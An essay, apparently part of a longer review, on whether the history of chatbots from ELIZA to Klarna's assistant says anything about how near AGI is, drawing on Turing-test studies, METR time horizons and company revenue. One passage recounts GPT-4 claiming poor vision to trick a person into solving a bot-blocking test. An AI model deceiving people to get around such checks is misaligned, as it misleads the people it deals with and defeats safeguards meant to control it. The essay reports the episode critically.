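Huang and colleagues conclude that automation did not make the conversations worse. That seems a little generous, since the ratings for clarity and responsiveness fell about three times as much as the other two ratings rose. In a later phase, the users themselves rated automated conversations slightly higher, but only 13 people answered. Evorus does show that a humbot can automate some of its work, about an eighth in this case, and still function.

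### Language models take the calls

Large language models changed the economics of chatbots, because one model can handle many kinds of exception without a separate fix for each. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known test. *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 字母榜 about employers who regret AI layoffs, recounts figures Klarna published in February 2024. In its first month, the company's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, about two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to profits that year.

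In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human representatives again so that customers could reach a person. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted the use of a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. This partial retreat left Klarna with a humbot, with software handling most of the work.

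The two-thirds figure counts chats that the assistant handled, including any in which the customer may have given up without getting the problem solved. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a higher figure at IBM, where an AI agent answers 94% of queries to the human resources department. But those queries come from IBM's own staff, who probably ask about a narrower range of things than the public does, and answering a query doesn't necessarily resolve it.

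Most companies have been more cautious than Klarna. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by Gartner, whose chatbot forecasts had been far off. Only 21% said their organization had cut human agents because of AI, and the average cut at those organizations was 16.7%. If all the organizations had similar numbers of agents, they cut about 3.5% of agents overall.

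Surveys disagree about how often companies reverse such cuts. In one that 字母榜 cites, the outplacement firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources staff involved in layoffs. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, about 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the positions. Over half had found that the cuts weren't worth it, because AI needed more human supervision than they had expected. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) says that in some studies roughly a third of such companies rehired people or had regrets. These surveys cover many kinds of job besides customer service, and Careerminds sells services to companies laying people off. Reversals clearly happen, but nobody has a reliable rate for customer service.

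At some firms, a person deals with the customer and software assists that person. L'Oréal's advisers used to click through about 15 screens in 10 minutes to issue a discount code. Now they type a request to an AI tool. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that such tools cut the time spent on each case by 64%. This arrangement saves labor even if the software can't finish any case alone.

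Customer service figures from 2024 and 2025 also come from weaker models than those now on sale. The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of the change. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

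Freelance projects are much longer than a query about a phone bill and rarely follow a script, so a rise this steep is hard to reconcile with the idea that exceptions must be automated one at a time. People are still needed, because a client who gave Claude Fable 5.2 ten such projects could expect about four to meet a professional standard, and someone would have to check all ten to identify them.

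## Are chatbots a path to general intelligence?

People who know the history of chatbots might conclude that the chatbots of 2016 to 2018 were not leading to AGI, that fluent conversation is weak evidence of general intelligence, or that AGI is far off. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but someone could accept the first two and still expect AGI next year.

The abstract of the 2019 paper comes closest to the conclusion about the old chatbots, since it reports how hard good chatbots were to build. In it, Grudin and Jacques promise implications for the goal of general intelligence but do not spell them out or say that AGI is far off.

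The chatbots of the boom did not lead directly to large language models, which owe little to slots and prewritten replies. But at least one chatbot company, Hugging Face, helped the later technology indirectly. Brinkman and Grudin mention its virtual companion from 2016, which used emotion detection to shape its replies. The company eventually dropped the companion and turned to machine-learning tools and a hub that hosts models, now including generative ones.

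### The skeptical argument

Grudin never sets out an argument that AGI is far off, but his papers contain the materials for one. It would go roughly like this:

- Engineers took conversation as the mark of intelligence. Brinkman and Grudin trace this to the Turing test.
- Conversational agents won attention by hiding what they didn't know. In Grudin's examples from 2023, ELIZA could meet a question about who Sylvia Plath was by asking whether she reminded the user of their mother, and Zo could change the subject to its yellow hat.
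- Even narrow tasks defeated automation. The 2019 abstract says that good chatbots were harder to make than developers expected, and Grudin's 2023 account of Facebook's M blames the exceptions.
- Each wave rose fast and then leveled off. Grudin describes both the intelligent assistants and the task-focused chatbots this way.

According to this argument, an impressive new chatbot probably has limits that are hard to see and will level off as earlier ones did, so it is not evidence that AGI is near. Brinkman and Grudin mention a similar view in 2024, but they attribute it to unnamed "others" and also present the opposite view, that AI will advance rapidly toward AGI.

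### Conversation as a test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party test that Turing proposed. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. If judges couldn't tell a program from a person, the program would be picked as the person in half of its games.

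Some of the programs also received instructions to play a particular character, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture.

| Program | Told to play the character? | Games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 far more often than the human when it played a character, but they picked it in only 36% of games when it didn't. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the difference came from its manner. ELIZA had almost no knowledge, yet it did about as well as the far more knowledgeable GPT-4o. A five-minute chat therefore doesn't mainly measure intelligence.

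The judges' behavior explains this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they gave reasons for a verdict, they most often cited writing style or the flow of the conversation.

The character also resembles Zo. Grudin points out that designers usually made virtual companions young, and that nobody expects young people to know everything. But GPT-4.5 has to hide its knowledge rather than its ignorance, as ELIZA did. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges decided that a witness was human because it lacked knowledge that any AI should have.

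All this is good evidence that a judge can learn little about a program's general intelligence from fluent small talk, but not that a fluent program must lack general intelligence. Turing wanted judges to be free to ask about almost any field of human endeavor, and a judge will learn much more about a program by spending an afternoon working through a proof with it than by making small talk.

### From narrow tasks to broad ones

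The failure of M was a poor guide to what large language models could do, as the Remote Labor Index has since shown. Software that can't reliably book a table makes software that can do everything seem hopeless only if developers have to build broad ability by adding up narrow ones. They more or less had to for chatbots made of slots and prewritten replies. Developers of large language models started with a model that had some competence at many things, and then adapted it to particular jobs.

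METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress in "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

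The tasks are largely software work, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, so it is weaker evidence about jobs where success is a matter of judgment. A restaurant would also have no use for a bot that got half its bookings wrong. Long horizons don't by themselves remove the need for people behind the software, but they do refute the premise that narrow tasks are too hard to automate, at least as a general rule.

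### Past waves and the next one

Grudin names ELIZA, Siri and M as agents that raised expectations and then disappointed them. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of another disappointment. If something has happened in all *n* similar cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 4/5 after three cases. A person who had just seen ChatGPT for the first time could reasonably have put the chance of another early plateau at 80%.

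But Siri's abilities had clearly flattened after a few years, while METR still finds rapid doubling four years after ChatGPT's release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wave headed for an early plateau would still be progressing this fast after four years one time in ten, and any other wave nine times in ten. The odds of an early plateau then fall from 4:1 to 4:9, or from 80% to about 31%. Other plausible numbers would give a different result, but the odds would still fall. Past disappointments are a reason to doubt a new wave, but they become a weaker reason the longer its progress continues.

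The rule also assumes that the cases are alike. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the current boom with the 1980s boom in expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing illnesses. Companies were investing around $1 billion a year in these programs by 1985, but they turned out to be unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, unable to learn and expensive to maintain. They also tended to automate a small part of a job. A program that solved diagnosis did little for doctors, because they spend little of their time on it.

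Senator finds real similarities. One technique again dominates research: 264 papers at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence mentioned large language models in their titles, up from two in 2023. Companies are again struggling to get results, and Senator cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of their generative AI pilots were failing. There are also large differences. Engineers wrote the rules of an expert system by hand, whereas a language model learns from text. In the 1980s, manufacturers made small quantities of specialized AI hardware, mainly for research labs, and general-purpose workstations soon overtook it. Some of the richest companies in the world now make such hardware.

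A common reply to the argument from past waves is that the chat interface stayed the same while the methods behind it changed, and these differences support that reply. ELIZA matched patterns, Zo looked up old replies, and ChatGPT composes new ones with a trained model. The interface doesn't determine the limits of the method behind it, though it is natural for someone in HCI to put all three in one series because users saw a text box every time. Grudin grants part of this. He opens his 2023 article by asking whether these models' interfaces are something new under the sun, and he answers yes.

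The reply needs more than the fact that language models are a new method, because every AI boom has had one. Expert systems were also new, and they came after logic-based programs had failed to cope with the richness of the real world. The reply must also show that the new method removes the particular obstacle that stopped the old one. Language models largely remove the labor of writing rules and replies by hand, but the case is weaker for confident mistakes, since language models make those too.

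Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, in a slow deflation toward realistic uses, or in an "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. The example of an explosion is the internet, which succeeded despite the excesses of the late 1990s. A crash in AI investment would therefore not show that the technology had stopped improving. Senator expects and hopes for the slow deflation, but does not rule out that larger models will reach AGI. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason, and without knowing that, the comparison can't show which ending is likely.

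Senator also places generative AI near the peak of Gartner's "hype cycle", a curve on which inflated expectations give way to a "trough of disillusionment". Because the curve always falls after its peak, placing a technology there assumes that disillusionment will follow.

Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026) make a similar assumption in *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*. They apply Grudin's see-saw between AI and HCI to the present, judge that HCI is in a winter, and look forward to a summer "when the development of AI technology stagnates". They offer no evidence that it will stagnate, but their advice on teaching doesn't really depend on this, because people will have to learn to design for AI whether or not it keeps improving.

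### Grudin's four challenges

In March 2023, when new models were arriving almost weekly, Grudin wrote that "prediction is not possible". He said that problems with revenue, models of the user, bad actors and accuracy had held back earlier agents and might hold back the new ones.

His view of revenue is the most clearly out of date. In 2023 he saw little evidence that anyone could profit from online conversation. A year later, he and Brinkman estimated that at the rate GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was selling, Microsoft would need more than a century to earn back its $13 billion investment. OpenAI's revenue has since risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic has grown faster. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times as much as a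 year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

OpenAI is still far from making a profit, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Two flat months are too few to establish a plateau, but they are consistent with the start of one.

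Anthropic told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, though Franzen also discusses an $80.7 billion loss that "needs unpacking". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all of them for computing. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current annual rate of revenue. Grudin was wrong about whether people would pay, but the kind of leveling-off he described would hurt these companies badly.

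His suggested way out also looks doubtful. He noted that shopkeepers made more money from gold rushes than most miners did, and that chatbot companies had likewise made money by selling tools to other developers. But according to Senator's history, the firms that sold empty "shells" for building expert systems found that the tools were not a viable business, because customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their field.

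Grudin recalled Socrates' complaint that a written text can't be adapted to each reader. He wrote that language models likewise "have no model of you", and that users would have to introduce themselves again in every conversation. This is out of date, as OpenAI began testing memory across conversations in ChatGPT in February 2024, and long-term memory is now common in both assistants and companions. Remembering facts about a user still falls short of a teacher's understanding of a particular student, which is what Socrates had in mind. Grudin's worry about privacy has become more pressing, since a bot that remembers what people confess to it stores more information that a lawyer could demand in a divorce.

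The warning about bad actors has held up best. Grudin expected the first threats to come from "malevolent people armed with" AI, not from AI itself. Brinkman and Grudin give an example from Zo, which offered a helpline link to users who seemed suicidal. Trolls faked distress to send emergency services out on false calls, and the team had to withdraw the feature. More capable software gives such people more ways to do harm. This is a reason to worry about AGI, but it hardly suggests that AGI is far off.

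The remaining problem is accuracy. Earlier companion chatbots could change the subject when they were stuck, but ChatGPT can't do the same because people come to it for answers. Grudin found the models of 2023 useful for some explorations and "startlingly unreliable" elsewhere, and thought that developers had to find a way to check the models' output. How far they have succeeded depends largely on whether someone can check the answer.

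### Reptiles and reasoning

In 2024 Brinkman and Grudin were more specific about what was missing, writing that large language models "do not reflect or learn". They compared the models to reptiles, which respond quickly and are confident even when they choose badly. Developers were trying to reach a "mammal stage" by adding memory and reflection, but each project had to do this separately for its own subject. One agent might learn to reason about real estate and another about medical care. The human level, with advanced reasoning and values, was even further off.

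The comparison borrows from a theory that divides the human brain into reptilian, mammalian and human layers, which Brinkman and Grudin call oversimplified in a footnote. One of their examples also fits the comparison badly. While doing a task on the web, GPT-4 claimed to have poor vision to get a person to solve a test meant to keep bots out. Brinkman and Grudin cite this to show that the model lacked values, and it does suggest that, but making up a cover story to get around an obstacle is not much like reptile behavior.

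"Do not reflect" no longer accurately describes the leading models. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models can try an approach, detect that it fails and start again.

A result from May 2026 shows how far this can go. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and rearranging them into two equilateral triangles that share a side, with all sides one unit long, gives five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this conjecture and that nine outside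 mathematicians had verified the proof. Specialists had failed to settle the question for eighty years, so a fast, confident guess would not have been enough.

The claim that chatbots "do not learn" has held up better. A model with memory can look up what a user told it last week, but the conversation doesn't normally change the model itself. A new employee gets better at the job after handling a hundred unusual bookings, while a language model generally needs retraining by its developers or notes to work from. This gap matters because the definition of AGI includes learning as broadly as a person does.

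Brinkman and Grudin also conceded that the challenges "could melt away" if developers attain AGI. This concession weakens the skeptical argument more than any of these results do. M failed on exceptions because it lacked general ability. A list of such failures shows how software performs without general intelligence, but it contains almost no information about how long software will lack it.

So the history of chatbots gives little support to the claim that AGI is far off, and the evidence from 2026 points against it. But that evidence doesn't show that AGI is here, because the best agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and don't learn from their failures as a freelancer would.

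### What sets the pace

A more durable kind of skepticism holds even if the technology keeps improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

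This fits much of what went wrong with chatbots. Some of the bots Grudin admired worked well but shut down because they had too few customers. Franzen reports newer examples from Anthropic's own filing, in which the company warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous agents. The company also warns that it remains unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, and a better model won't settle that question.

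The revenue figures are the main difficulty for this view, because customers who increase their spending on one company's models fourteenfold in a year are not waiting for institutions to catch up. Still, fast sales are compatible with slow effects, since a company can buy access to a model in an afternoon and then take years to reorganize its work around it.
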